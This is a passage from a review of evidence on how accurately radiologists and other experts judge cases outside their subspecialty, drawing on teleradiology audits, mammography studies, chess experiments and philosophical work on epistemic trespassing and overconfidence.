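Hospital radiologists reported discrepancies to the company voluntarily, and they reported major or minor ones in only about 0.4% of examinations. Researchers who check every case find far more. Crone and colleagues cite a pooled rate of 7.7% for CT scans, with major discrepancies in 2.4%. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations and found discrepancies that would alter patient management in 5.6%. Unlike the residents, the teleradiology readers were fully qualified, but that can hardly explain a major discrepancy rate as low as 0.14%. If their true rate was 2.4%, the hospitals reported about one major discrepancy in 17. *Auditing radiology reports* makes the same criticism of large teleradiology studies in general.

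If hospitals report one error in 17 whoever made it, under-reporting doesn't change the relative risk between matched and unmatched readers. Reporting one group's errors more readily would distort it. Suppose that matched readers made major errors in 2% of common examinations and unmatched readers in 3%. If hospitals reported 1 in 15 of the matched readers' errors and 1 in 21 of the unmatched readers' errors, the recorded rates would be 0.13% and 0.14%, as Chong and colleagues found.

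Reporting could plausibly differ by that much. A community radiologist, who covers several areas, may fail to notice an error in someone else's report that a neuroradiologist would have avoided. Geijer and Geijer describe Bell and Patel's study of 1,303 body CT scans, in which more specialised second readers found more clinically relevant discrepancies. The company's records would then be missing the errors that only a specialist would catch, and unmatched readers probably make more of those errors.

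Only a much larger imbalance in reporting could hide a gap as large as the one in the tumour study. If unmatched readers made three times as many major errors on common examinations, hospitals would have had to report matched readers' errors at nearly three times the rate of unmatched readers' errors to produce these figures, which seems unlikely for routine emergency work. The teleradiology data are therefore reasonable evidence against a threefold gap on common examinations, but not against a gap of a third or a half.

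### Specialists compared with trainees

In many teaching hospitals, subspecialists take turns covering the emergency department, where much of the work lies outside their area. In *Preliminary Reports in the Emergency Department*, Branstetter and colleagues (2007) examined whether subspecialists did this work better than residents, using 65,780 preliminary reports from one large academic centre. A radiologist later reviewed each report and recorded any difference that might immediately affect care, so the study did not depend on voluntary reporting.

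| Author of the preliminary report | X-rays | CT scans | All examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency clinicians | 2.4% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Residents | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Junior radiologists | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Senior radiologists | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Senior radiologists working outside their subspecialty had a much lower error rate than emergency clinicians, who are not radiologists, once the mix of scans is taken into account. Their overall rate in the last column is only slightly lower because 85% of their reports were on CT scans, while 98% of the clinicians' reports were on X-rays, which produce few errors. If the clinicians had read the same mix as the senior radiologists, with their own error rate for each type of scan, their overall rate would have been about 3.8%.

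The radiologists had no such advantage over residents. On CT scans their error rate was half a percentage point higher, with a confidence interval from 0.1 points lower to 1 point higher. Years of subspecialty practice therefore helped them little, if at all, on these scans, and they may have been somewhat less accurate than the residents, though not far less accurate. Residents are also a more demanding comparison than their trainee status suggests, because they rotate through the whole field and regularly read emergency scans. Branstetter and colleagues did not compare these results with the same radiologists' accuracy in their own subspecialties, so the size of any loss is unknown.

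A recent European study of children's scans found a much wider gap in the same direction. In *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* (2025), Klein, Offiah and colleagues asked paediatric radiologists at seven centres to review 464 examinations from nights, weekends and holidays. The reviewers disputed 17.4% of residents' diagnoses and 36.6% of those by "general" radiologists, a group that included radiologists with any subspecialty other than paediatrics. They judged that a correct diagnosis would have had direct clinical consequences in 8.9% of the residents' cases and 23.6% of the general radiologists'.

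The same reviewers disputed none of the 59 reports by paediatric radiologists. That is suspiciously few, because at the 15.1% rate that Guérin and colleagues found among neuroradiologists reading blind, Klein's reviewers would have disputed about nine. Klein's reviewers knew who had written each report and could see what happened to the child afterwards, and nobody independently confirmed the final diagnoses. The comparison between residents and general radiologists may be fairer, but with only seven centres it could reflect differences between hospitals. For example, general radiologists would look worse than they were if they covered most nights at a hospital with a strict reviewer.

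### Specialists and generalists reading mammograms

Success is easier to measure in screening mammography than in most of radiology, because researchers can count the cancers each group of readers finds. AuntMinnie's *Multiple-reading protocol bolsters interpretation for non-mammographers* describes a study by Sickles, Wolverton and Dee (2002) of 47,798 screening examinations in San Francisco. Three breast specialists found 6.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 4.9% of the women for further tests. Seven general radiologists found 3.4 per 1,000 and recalled 7.1%. Greater caution can't explain the specialists' higher detection rate, because they recalled a smaller share of women.

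However, some of the specialists' advantage probably came from the help they had. At their breast centre, at least two residents and a fellow looked at each examination before the specialist did. General radiologists who read at the same centre did better than those who read alone at another clinic, and Sickles and colleagues attributed that difference to the extra readers.

Leung and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison at a community hospital without second readers or computer assistance. AuntMinnie reports that in 106,405 screening examinations, specialists found 2.5 cancers per 1,000 and generalists 2.0, with almost the same recall rates (6.5% and 6.7%). The specialists' advantage was 5 cancers per 10,000 women, compared with 26 in the earlier study. Neither study assigned women to readers at random, so small differences in the women's cancer risk could also have affected these figures.

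Specialists and generalists differed more in how much breast imaging they did in the first study. Its specialists each read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, while the clinic's three generalists had to read only 480 to meet the minimum standard. In Leung's study, the specialists spent about three times as much of their working time on breast imaging as the generalists did. The smaller gap in Leung's study fits the idea that accuracy depends on regular practice as well as specialist status, but two studies are too few to establish this.

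A national study, *Radiologist characteristics associated with interpretive performance of screening mammography* (2021), also links subspecialisation in breast imaging to better performance. But radiologists in the study who performed breast ultrasound did worse on several measures. Performing ultrasound is unlikely to make anyone worse at reading mammograms, so this result suggests that radiologists' patients and workplaces differ in ways the analysis did not capture. Such differences could also partly explain the link with subspecialisation.

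All three mammography studies measure only the benefit of specialising, because the generalists read mammograms as part of their normal work.

### Patients in the care of an unmatched specialist

*Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care* (Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues, 2002) covers all three kinds of doctor needed to test the collapse claim outside radiology. The study used 5,112 admissions to six hospitals around Cleveland for pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure or upper gut bleeding. Some patients had a subspecialist in the relevant area, such as a cardiologist for heart failure, others had a general internist, and 25% had a subspecialist in a different area.

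After adjustment for illness severity, patients of unmatched subspecialists stayed in hospital longer than patients of matched ones, by 23% for heart failure, 22% for bleeding and 14% for pneumonia. Patients of unmatched subspecialists also stayed longer than general internists' patients, by 16%, 15% and 18% respectively. One would expect this pattern if narrow practice made doctors worse outside their area than colleagues who had never specialised.

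Length of stay is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because a doctor may keep a patient longer out of caution or while waiting for a colleague's advice. Deaths are a better measure, and the odds of dying in hospital were 1.46 times as high with an unmatched subspecialist as with a matched one. If 5% of the matched subspecialists' patients had died, about 7% of the unmatched subspecialists' patients would have. This result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.047). The finding that unmatched subspecialists did worse than generalists concerns length of stay, not deaths. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* (Scott and Campbell, 2018) cites this study for the claim that specialists outside their area are less efficient diagnosticians than generalists. The study does not support that claim, because Weingarten and colleagues did not measure diagnosis.

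The patients may also have differed in ways that severity scores don't measure. A liver specialist might admit a patient with heart failure because the patient already has liver disease, which would itself lengthen the stay and raise the risk of death. Doyle (2020), in *Physician Characteristics and Patient Survival*, points out that patients may be unusual in some way if their doctor rarely treats their condition. He also describes a study of stroke patients in which 4.6% of those treated by neurologists died in hospital, compared with 9.5% of those treated by general practitioners. But when the researchers compared hospitals instead of individual patients, those that assigned more patients to neurologists did not have lower death rates.

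Doyle's own study avoids much of this problem because which doctors are on duty when an emergency patient arrives is close to random within a hospital over a short period. He compared heart-failure patients who arrived when more cardiologists were available with those who arrived when fewer were. The first group were more likely to have a cardiologist, had more invasive procedures, and were more likely to survive the following year. This is evidence that matching patients to specialists itself helps, at least for treatment. But the usual alternative to a cardiologist in his data was a general internist, so the study doesn't test whether a subspecialist in another area does worse than a generalist.

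### Does the rarity of the case explain the differences?

Rozenberg found a large gap for suspected tumours, and Chong found a small one for common emergency examinations. Perhaps unmatched experts handle routine cases nearly as well as matched experts but make more errors on rare ones, in which case both results could be true. Suppose 1 examination in 1,000 shows a tumour like those in Rozenberg's study. Unmatched readers make serious errors on 27.9% of these and matched readers on 9.2%, and both make errors on 2% of all other examinations. Their overall error rates would be 2.03% and 2.01%, a difference that might not be detectable even with six million examinations.

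If the tumours made up 1 examination in 100, the overall error rate would be 2.26% for unmatched readers and 2.07% for matched readers. Unmatched readers would make 9% more errors, which is consistent with Chong's result for common examinations. A small average difference therefore doesn't rule out a larger one for patients with tumours.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of matched readers should also grow as examinations become more specialised. In the teleradiology data, it grew only for musculoskeletal scans and shrank for brain, spine and abdominal scans.

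That is evidence against rarity as an explanation, though weaker than the size of the study would suggest. Chong and colleagues classified types of examination, not diseases, and an advanced scan may show something ordinary while a common one shows something rare. Voluntary reporting is also least reliable for rare diseases, which matter most to this test, because hospital radiologists are least likely to notice mistakes about diseases they seldom see.

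Other studies found gaps on common findings. In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, the original reports mentioned a lung nodule in 98 of 243 chest scans. Non-specialists or outside contractors made all 24 errors. Only 4 of these were missed nodules. In the other 20, the report gave wrong advice about what to do next or none at all. British guidelines base that advice on the nodule's size and appearance and on the patient's circumstances. So these readers had usually seen the nodule but failed to apply a rule that the chest specialist used every week. A single chest radiologist at the same hospital decided what counted as an error, which may have favoured specialist colleagues with similar habits.

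Many of the disputed diagnoses in Klein's study were also of common conditions, such as fractures and pneumonia. In one case the first reader reported a fracture, but the reviewer saw normal ossification centres, the places where a child's bone is still forming. Paediatric radiologists see these constantly, unlike radiologists who mostly read adults' scans. The same image can be routine for one expert and unusual for another, and data on how common a condition is in the population don't capture this difference.

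Matched experts also don't always do better on difficult cases. In *Can Experienced Observers Differentiate between Lipoma and Well-Differentiated Liposarcoma Using Only MRI?*, readers had to tell a harmless fatty lump from a cancer that looks very similar. They were right in 69% of 600 readings. Musculoskeletal radiologists scored 69%, and orthopaedic oncologists, who are not radiologists, scored 68%. The oncologists treat these tumours and know them well, so they were outsiders more by training than by experience. Still, the result suggests that extra radiology training helps little when the images don't contain enough information to tell the two apart.

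The gap seems to depend on whether matched experts know something useful about a case that others don't. This is often true of rare tumours, which would explain why they produce some of the largest differences. It can also be true of lung nodules and children's bones, although they are common. It isn't true of an emergency scan with an obvious bleed, or of a fatty lump that nobody can classify reliably.

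Differences in checking may explain some of the remaining difference. In the studies of tumours, children's scans and lung nodules, a subspecialist in the relevant area examined every case. In the teleradiology study, radiologists at community hospitals reported only what they noticed and chose to pass on. The studies with the hardest cases also had the most specialised checkers. None of these studies had matched and unmatched subspecialists read the same mix of routine and rare cases blind, with the correct diagnoses already established, so the effects of the cases and of the checking can't be fully separated.

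Radiology practices could avoid much of the risk by passing cases to a colleague with the relevant training. In Rozenberg's study, 98% of the practices employed a radiologist with musculoskeletal fellowship training, yet radiologists without that training reported 68% of the scans. Rozenberg and colleagues suggest that time pressure may be the reason. Many of those radiologists may also not have recognised that a case should go to someone else.

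## Why does accuracy fall, and do experts notice?

Radiologists can pass a difficult case to a better-qualified colleague only if they notice that they need to. They will probably notice if a scan of a thigh tumour looks like nothing they have seen before, but not if it looks like a familiar condition and is actually something else. Psychologists have found evidence of both kinds of failure, mainly in experiments with doctors and chess players.

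### How experts recognise a case

According to the main explanation of expert judgment, experts store many specific patterns and recognise new cases by matching them to these patterns. Outside their own area they have fewer patterns to match, so they recognise cases more slowly and less accurately.

*On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes how doctors might acquire such patterns. For example, medical students first learn acute bacterial endocarditis, a dangerous infection of the heart valves, as a chain of causes. Bacteria enter the blood, perhaps from a dirty needle, and settle on a valve. The valve becomes inflamed and leaks, which produces a murmur, and infected fragments travel to the eyes or kidneys. A student with a new patient works through this chain link by link.

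After seeing several such patients, doctors compress the chain into a few broad concepts, such as "sepsis" and "aortic insufficiency" (a leaking aortic valve). Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation. With more experience, doctors build these concepts into an "illness script", a typical story of the disease covering who gets it, how it starts and what it leads to, with little physiology. They diagnose a patient by finding a script that seems to fit and checking the details against it. They also draw on memories of individual patients.

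Some of the evidence comes from a memory experiment in which students and specialists in internal medicine spent either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes recalling what they knew about endocarditis, then read a case of it for 30 seconds. The longer preparation helped the students remember more of the case but made no difference to the specialists. Apparently the students needed their knowledge of causes to make sense of the case, whereas the specialists picked out the few facts that fitted a script.

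The specialists still remembered the physiology. In another experiment, 20 people thought aloud while diagnosing an inflamed pancreas, then explained the underlying processes. The two accounts overlapped by 14.9% for novices and 56.2% for experts, which suggests that the experts' clinical concepts already contained the physiology. Schmidt and Boshuizen propose that older knowledge stays in memory in layers, and that doctors return to it when no script fits. If so, specialists outside their area would slow down and reason from causes, as students do.

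### Chess players outside their openings

Psychologists have long used chess to study expertise, and Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, compare it to the fruit fly in biology. Strong players specialise much as radiologists do. They prepare a limited number of openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position.

*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) tested expert chess players of about equal overall strength who specialised in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from inside and outside their specialities. Because positions familiar to one player could be unfamiliar to another, differences in difficulty can't easily explain the results. Few studies of doctors come as close to measuring a true loss of accuracy.

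Inside their own openings, the players performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. That is conventionally about 200 rating points, enough for the stronger player to expect to score about 76% against the weaker one. The effect is large, but Bilalić and colleagues describe it as a gain inside the speciality, not as a fall below the player's general level outside it. The choice of baseline matters because players can often steer rated games towards openings they know, so their ratings may already include some of the benefit of specialising.

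In unfamiliar positions, the players also compared more moves but followed each one less far ahead than in familiar positions, presumably because they were less sure which ones to examine. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that an expert's approach to a problem depends more on familiarity with it than on general strategy.

Chess players can usually tell from the board whether they know the opening, but radiologists may not be able to tell whether a case is outside their experience. For example, a radiologist looking at a lump in the thigh may not know whether it is a routine finding or a rare tumour.

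### Do doctors reason differently outside their specialty?

Schmidt and Boshuizen helped to test their prediction in an experiment reported in *The robustness of medical expertise* (Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues, 2002). Cardiologists and pulmonologists (lung specialists) studied and diagnosed two heart cases and two lung cases, recalled what they could of each, and explained the patients' signs and symptoms. Both groups were faster and more accurate on cases from their own specialty.

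Neither the doctors' recall nor their explanations differed significantly outside their specialty. If they had fallen back on textbook reasoning, their explanations should have become more like students', with more physiology and more remembered detail. Rikers and colleagues concluded that specialists do not switch to a different kind of reasoning when they leave their specialty.

Rikers and colleagues (2003) found a similar result in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*. They showed cardiologists, pulmonologists and advanced students two heart cases in four stages: history, physical examination, laboratory data and additional findings. The groups differed mainly in how quickly and accurately they dealt with each stage. The researchers had expected those without specialist knowledge to concentrate on different stages from the cardiologists.

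However, heart and lung medicine overlap. Both deal with breathlessness and chest pain, and many patients have both kinds of disease, so a pulmonologist probably knows a fair number of heart scripts. With so few cases, a modest change in reasoning might also have gone undetected.

Other researchers did find that doctors reason differently outside their specialty. *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization In Diagnostic Explanation* (Patel, Arocha and Groen, 1987) summarises earlier work with cardiologists and endocrinologists (specialists in hormonal diseases). On typical cases from their own specialty, these doctors reasoned forwards from the findings to a diagnosis. When a case was very difficult or outside their specialty, they reasoned backwards, starting with a possible diagnosis and trying to fit the findings to it. Doctors working outside their specialty also kept forming new hypotheses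 as they read, while specialists reached the right one early and treated later findings as support for it.

There is therefore better evidence that experts are slower and less accurate outside their subspecialty than that they reason differently there. Their method may change only when a case is unfamiliar enough. If pulmonologists do explain heart cases much as they explain lung cases, a colleague reading the explanation would find little sign that the diagnosis was less reliable.

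### Pulling cases towards a familiar diagnosis

Besides lacking patterns for cases outside their own field, experts may apply patterns from their field where they don't belong. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave 32 doctors from four subspecialties of internal medicine four patient cases each. The doctors thought of more possible diagnoses inside their own specialty than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable. Hashem and colleagues described this as a tendency to "pull" cases towards the specialty.

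The number of diagnoses is weak evidence of bias, because someone who knows more heart diseases will think of more of them. The higher probabilities are stronger evidence, though they could also come from a habit that works well in the doctor's own clinic. Suppose a set of symptoms fits a heart disease and a lung disease equally well. If 70% of the patients with those symptoms in a cardiology clinic have the heart disease, a cardiologist there is right to put its probability at 70%. The same estimate would be much too high in a ward where only 30% of such patients have it.

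Patel and colleagues found a similar tendency when they asked six cardiologists, six psychiatrists and six surgeons to explain one case of endocarditis. The patient was a 27-year-old unemployed man with four days of fever and chills, a heart murmur and a brief loss of vision in one eye. He had puncture wounds in his arm and said a cat had bitten him. A full explanation had five parts, and the table shows how many doctors in each group explained each one.

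| Part of the case | Cardiologists | Psychiatrists | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug injection | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Infection | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sudden onset | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaking heart valve | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fragments in the bloodstream | 5 | 2 | 3 |

All the cardiologists explained the leaking valve, and most of the psychiatrists explained the drug use. One psychiatrist attributed the fever, fast pulse and bleeding in the eye to stress and the injected drugs, and did not mention the heart. A surgeon who concentrated on infection suspected endocarditis and traced it to dirty needles.

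Even the cardiologists, whose specialty includes the diseased valve, left parts of the case unexplained. Only one of the six explained the sudden onset, though missing it could change the treatment and endanger the patient's life. Out of a possible 30 explanations per group, the cardiologists gave 18, the psychiatrists 16 and the surgeons 22. Six doctors per group and a single case are too few to rank the specialties, but the results suggest that experts concentrate on the familiar part of a case even when the case belongs mainly to their own field.

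Pulling a case towards one's own field differs from ignorance because it makes errors predictable. For example, 30 of 100 cardiologists and 30 of 100 kidney specialists might misdiagnose a patient with a lung disease. If they were pulling the case towards their own fields, the cardiologists would mostly name heart diseases and the kidney specialists kidney diseases. If they merely lacked knowledge, the two groups would give similar wrong answers.

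If specialists in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, a second opinion from that field may provide less reassurance than one from another field. Suppose cardiologists and kidney specialists have the same overall error rate on a case, but 24% of the cardiologists wrongly diagnose heart failure and only 6% of the kidney specialists do. Two cardiologists chosen at random would agree on heart failure about 6% of the time, four times as often as a cardiologist and a kidney specialist (about 1.4%).

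Researchers disagree about how much such biases matter in diagnosis generally. Many trace most diagnostic errors to them, but Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that knowledge plays the central role. Bias and lack of knowledge are hard to separate in an expert working outside their subspecialty, because a familiar diagnosis is most tempting to someone who doesn't know the alternatives. The psychiatrist may have settled on drugs as the explanation out of habit, or because no script for endocarditis came to mind.

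### Do outsiders do worse than novices?

Mars (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*: when a problem just outside experts' field resembles those they know but has different causes, their expertise reliably makes them do worse than novices. In Mars's account, experts see the resemblance and confidently apply the wrong method, while novices, who have no method to apply, proceed with caution. Mars argues that the danger is greatest when the two fields share a vocabulary, when others demand an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late.

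Mars presents this as theory and reports no new data, so the claim depends on earlier evidence. The main example is the 2008 financial crisis. People trained in physics and mathematics had built models of financial risk using methods that work for physical systems. But prices, unlike the behavior of particles, depend partly on what traders believe, including their belief in the models. Mars points out that novices would not have built these models, but this doesn't show that they would have judged the risks any better.

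Mars also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts did only slightly better than chance and famous experts did worse than less famous ones. These results compare experts with chance and with one another, so they can't show that experts do worse than novices. They also don't separate out the forecasts that experts made outside their own fields.

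Experts outside their specialty have usually done better than novices in studies that compare the two. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and American high-school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places outperformed the students. These historians considered each witness's perspective and intentions, a skill that carried over from their own fields, while the students interpreted the documents through their own experience.

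Radiologists reading outside their subspecialty performed roughly like residents on emergency scans, and apparently worse than residents on the children's scans in Klein and colleagues' study. The second result is closer to what Mars predicts, but residents are qualified doctors, not novices in Mars's sense.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested the mechanism by giving chess players problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Even experts often failed to find the better solution once they had seen the familiar one. Their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, a far larger drop than the one from playing outside their own openings.

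This shows how badly a familiar pattern can mislead an expert, at least in problems designed to mislead. But the strongest players were the least affected, which is the opposite of what one would expect if expertise itself caused the error, as Mars supposes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all the problems were in chess and Mars's claim is about experts who cross into another field.

A fairer test would give experts and novices two sets of problems from a neighbouring field, one that the usual method of the experts' own field can solve and one that it can't. The researchers would sort the problems in advance, so that nobody could explain away a result by deciding afterwards how alike the two fields were. If the experts did better than the novices on the first set and worse on the second, Mars would be right about problems of that kind. The present evidence supports a weaker conclusion,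 that unmatched experts do worse than matched ones and sometimes make confident mistakes because they see a familiar pattern.

### Ballantyne's case against trespassing

Ballantyne asks what experts should do when they realise a question is outside their competence. He calls those who pass judgment anyway epistemic trespassers. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Pauling insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, and he accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found otherwise.

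For Ballantyne, experts need enough relevant evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. A field is a set of questions, and can be very narrow. A neuroradiologist who reports a thigh tumour without the knowledge or skill to judge it reliably is therefore trespassing, even if their certificate permits it.

Ballantyne thinks that trespassing is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that they take evidence or skills from more than one field to answer. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently may be trespassing on the other three fields without obviously leaving geology.

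He argues that someone who knows a question is hybridized, and is an expert in only one of its fields, also knows that their judgment leaves out relevant evidence or skills. Such a judgment is unreliable, so he concludes that the expert has a reason to be less confident, unless there is some special reason to think the omission does no harm.

He considers three such reasons and finds that experts can seldom rely on them:

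- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is true of astrology, but outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether a field is worthless.
- The expert's own evidence already settles the question. If it did, the experts in the other fields would probably not still be arguing about it.
- The expert's skills carry over to the other field. They sometimes do, but people find it hard to know in advance when they will.

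Ballantyne supports the last point with research on the transfer of skills. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit the target than boys who had not. The same principle applied at both depths. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare because they did not see that the two had the same structure.

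The argument is most convincing for fields as far apart as chemistry and medicine. Radiologists have more reason to think their skills carry over to a neighbouring subspecialty, because they trained in it as residents and use the same kinds of image. But Ballantyne also says that experts need a track record in the other field before they can trust their judgment there. A radiologist who reads brain scans well but sees only two thigh tumours a year, and never learns the biopsy results, has no such record with thigh tumours.

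Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, reply that trespassers can justify themselves by their skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom they should defer. Ballantyne does not want experts to avoid other fields altogether. He distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and suggests that trespassers work with people from the other field who can test their answers.

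This advice assumes that experts know when they are judging questions outside their expertise, and Ballantyne doubts that they usually do. He relies on the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack it don't realise what they are missing. Mars disputes this evidence, saying that the effect is largely a statistical artefact. If people's estimates of their scores are only loosely related to their actual scores, the lowest scorers will tend to overestimate themselves and the highest scorers to underestimate themselves, even if both groups have equally good insight.

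### Do experts know when they are out of their depth?

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) avoids this dispute by comparing the same people inside and outside their own area. The researchers asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions. Half were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on only one subject. For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value.

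If they had judged their own knowledge correctly, about 90% of these ranges would have contained the true value. In both areas, the actual share was far lower.

| Type of question | Own area | Other area |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% |

On percentages, people's estimates were further from the truth outside their own area, but they also gave wider ranges there. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 3 points that was not statistically significant. People evidently noticed that they knew less about the other subject, but they overestimated their knowledge of both.

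They adjusted less well when estimating quantities. The students made larger errors than the professionals on IT questions but still gave narrower ranges. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this happened because the numbers were so large. The true values for the IT questions averaged more than 27 billion, and the students may have found it hard to make their ranges wide enough.

These results suggest that experts can sense a difference in their knowledge, but the confidence they express is still discouraging. The results may not fully apply to professional judgment, because attending a university gives students only limited expertise, and neither group made estimates like these in its ordinary work. A radiologist also knows the neighbouring subspecialties much better than most students know the IT industry, so radiologists may find it harder to notice where their expertise ends.

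Feeling like an expert can make it even harder to notice the limits of one's knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes experiments in which people rated how well they knew a list of terms, some of which the researchers had invented. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "meta-toxins", and this difference remained when people were warned that some terms were made up. One of the researchers explained that people judge how well they know a term partly by how much they think they know about the subject.

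Actual knowledge has the opposite effect. In the 17 studies combined in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of terms that didn't exist. Knowledge made the most difference among people who felt like experts, who were otherwise the most prone to such claims. Unmatched experts may therefore be at risk of overclaiming, since they have less of the specific knowledge that would protect them but may still feel like experts because they know the wider field well.

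Experts don't fully recognise their limits even within their own fields. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared how confident experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were when their answers were right and when they were wrong. Experts were less overconfident overall and tended to be better at telling what they knew from what they didn't, but they still made systematic errors. Barksdale, in *The Overconfidence Game*, quotes Han and Dunning's conclusion that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know".

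Whether experts notice a mistake may also depend on what kind it is. The doctors in Rikers's first experiment were slower on cases from the other specialty, and a doctor struggling to find a diagnosis could take the delay as a sign to ask for help. A false match gives no such sign if it comes to mind as quickly as a correct one. Mars suggests that careful thought won't necessarily help then, because the expert will use it to elaborate the mistaken explanation. The psychiatrist who blamed the injected drugs had an explanation for the fever, the pulse and the bleeding in the eye, and so had little reason to look further.

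Researchers could test this by giving radiologists a mixture of matched and unmatched cases with known answers and asking how confident they are in each diagnosis. If the explanation is right, radiologists would be suitably doubtful about tumours that look strange to them but too confident about tumours that look like something familiar. A hospital that relied on its radiologists to refer doubtful cases would then catch many of the strange-looking tumours but miss the familiar-looking ones.

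People who depend on experts may not correct for this overconfidence, because they expect experts to be much better than outsiders at judging their own knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions in their experiment. The students expected 75% of the ranges to contain the true value for questions about people's own area, and 48% for questions about the other area. They predicted a gap of 27 points, but the actual gap was 3 points.

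## Do reviewers catch fewer errors outside their own field?

A colleague's report can point a checker to something they would have missed. But it doesn't help with anything the colleague overlooked, so the checker has to know where to look. It therefore isn't obvious whether experts lose more accuracy outside their subspecialty when they check a colleague's report or when they make the diagnosis themselves.

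### Radiologists checking emergency scans

Bell and Patel (2014), in *The degree of abdominal imaging (AI) subspecialization of the reviewing radiologist*, compared second readers with one another, whereas most second-opinion studies compare a first reader with a more specialised second one. They used records from a university department where each radiologist belonged mainly to one section, but the radiologist on call at night reported emergency scans of all kinds. If that radiologist came from outside the abdominal section, a member of the section later reviewed the body CT scans and listed any discrepancies.

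According to an earlier conference abstract with the same title, by Bell, Patel and colleagues (2011), the section had 13 radiologists. Six were primary members, who spent more than half their clinical time on abdominal imaging. The other seven were secondary members, who spent less than half their time on it and belonged mainly to another section.

Over six months in 2010, the primary members found discrepancies that could affect the patient's care in 33 of the 742 scans they reviewed (4.4%), compared with 11 of 561 (2.0%) for the secondary members. The relative risk is 2.3, though with so few discrepancies it could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. Primary members who did almost only abdominal imaging found more than the other primary members. The secondary members also read abdominal scans regularly, so a neuroradiologist who never does might find even fewer discrepancies.

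Bell and Patel had no reference standard, so some of the primary members' extra discrepancies may have been mistaken. The primary members may also just have been fussier, since they found more incidental discrepancies, which would not affect care (in 10.5% of scans, compared with about 6%). But fussiness should mostly add trivial corrections, and the primary members' lead was, if anything, larger for the discrepancies that mattered.

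This pattern could also arise if primary members checked a larger share of complicated scans. Suppose that 10% of reports on complicated scans and 1% of reports on simple ones contain an important error, and that both groups of checkers catch every error. Complicated scans would have to make up 38% of the primary members' scans and only 11% of the secondary members' to produce the rates that Bell and Patel found. A smaller imbalance is plausible, for example if secondary members sometimes pass difficult scans to colleagues, but one this large is harder to believe because all the scans were after-hours emergency CTs from the same hospital.

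Case mix is a bigger problem in two Norwegian studies by Lauritzen and colleagues (2016), which Geijer and Geijer include in their review. Second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 abdominal CT reports and 9% of 1,023 chest CT reports. Abdominal radiologists were more likely than other second readers to make such changes to abdominal reports, and chest radiologists were more likely to make them to chest reports. However, the first reader chose which scans to send for a second reading. A radiologist who is worried about a scan may look for a specialist, but ask whoever is free about a routine one. Specialists would then correct more reports because they received more faulty ones, even if they were no better at checking.

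Lauritzen and colleagues also found fewer important changes when an abdominal radiologist had written the first report. This is harder to explain by selection, because specialists presumably ask for help only with scans that are hard even for them. But the second readers may have hesitated to change a specialist's report, or lacked the knowledge to spot its errors.

Specialist checkers make mistakes too. Lindgren and colleagues (2014), whose study is also in Geijer and Geijer's review, examined 398 outside scans. Specialists in abdominal imaging found discrepancies of high or medium clinical importance in 12.5% of the reports. The specialists' own readings had discrepancies of medium importance in 2%. They tended to see problems in normal scans and to miss things in complicated ones.

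Here too, success is easier to measure in screening mammography. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number of readers on screening outcome* examined eight radiologists working in 28 different pairs. Adding a second reader raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6% and caught 37 more cancers. Two of the eight were specialised breast radiologists, and as second readers they found 25 of the 37.

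If all eight had been equally good and had done equal numbers of second readings, the two specialists would have found about 9. Workloads varied, with pairs reading between 757 and 7,484 mammograms. But the specialists would have had to do about two-thirds of all the second readings for workload alone to explain the 25 they found.

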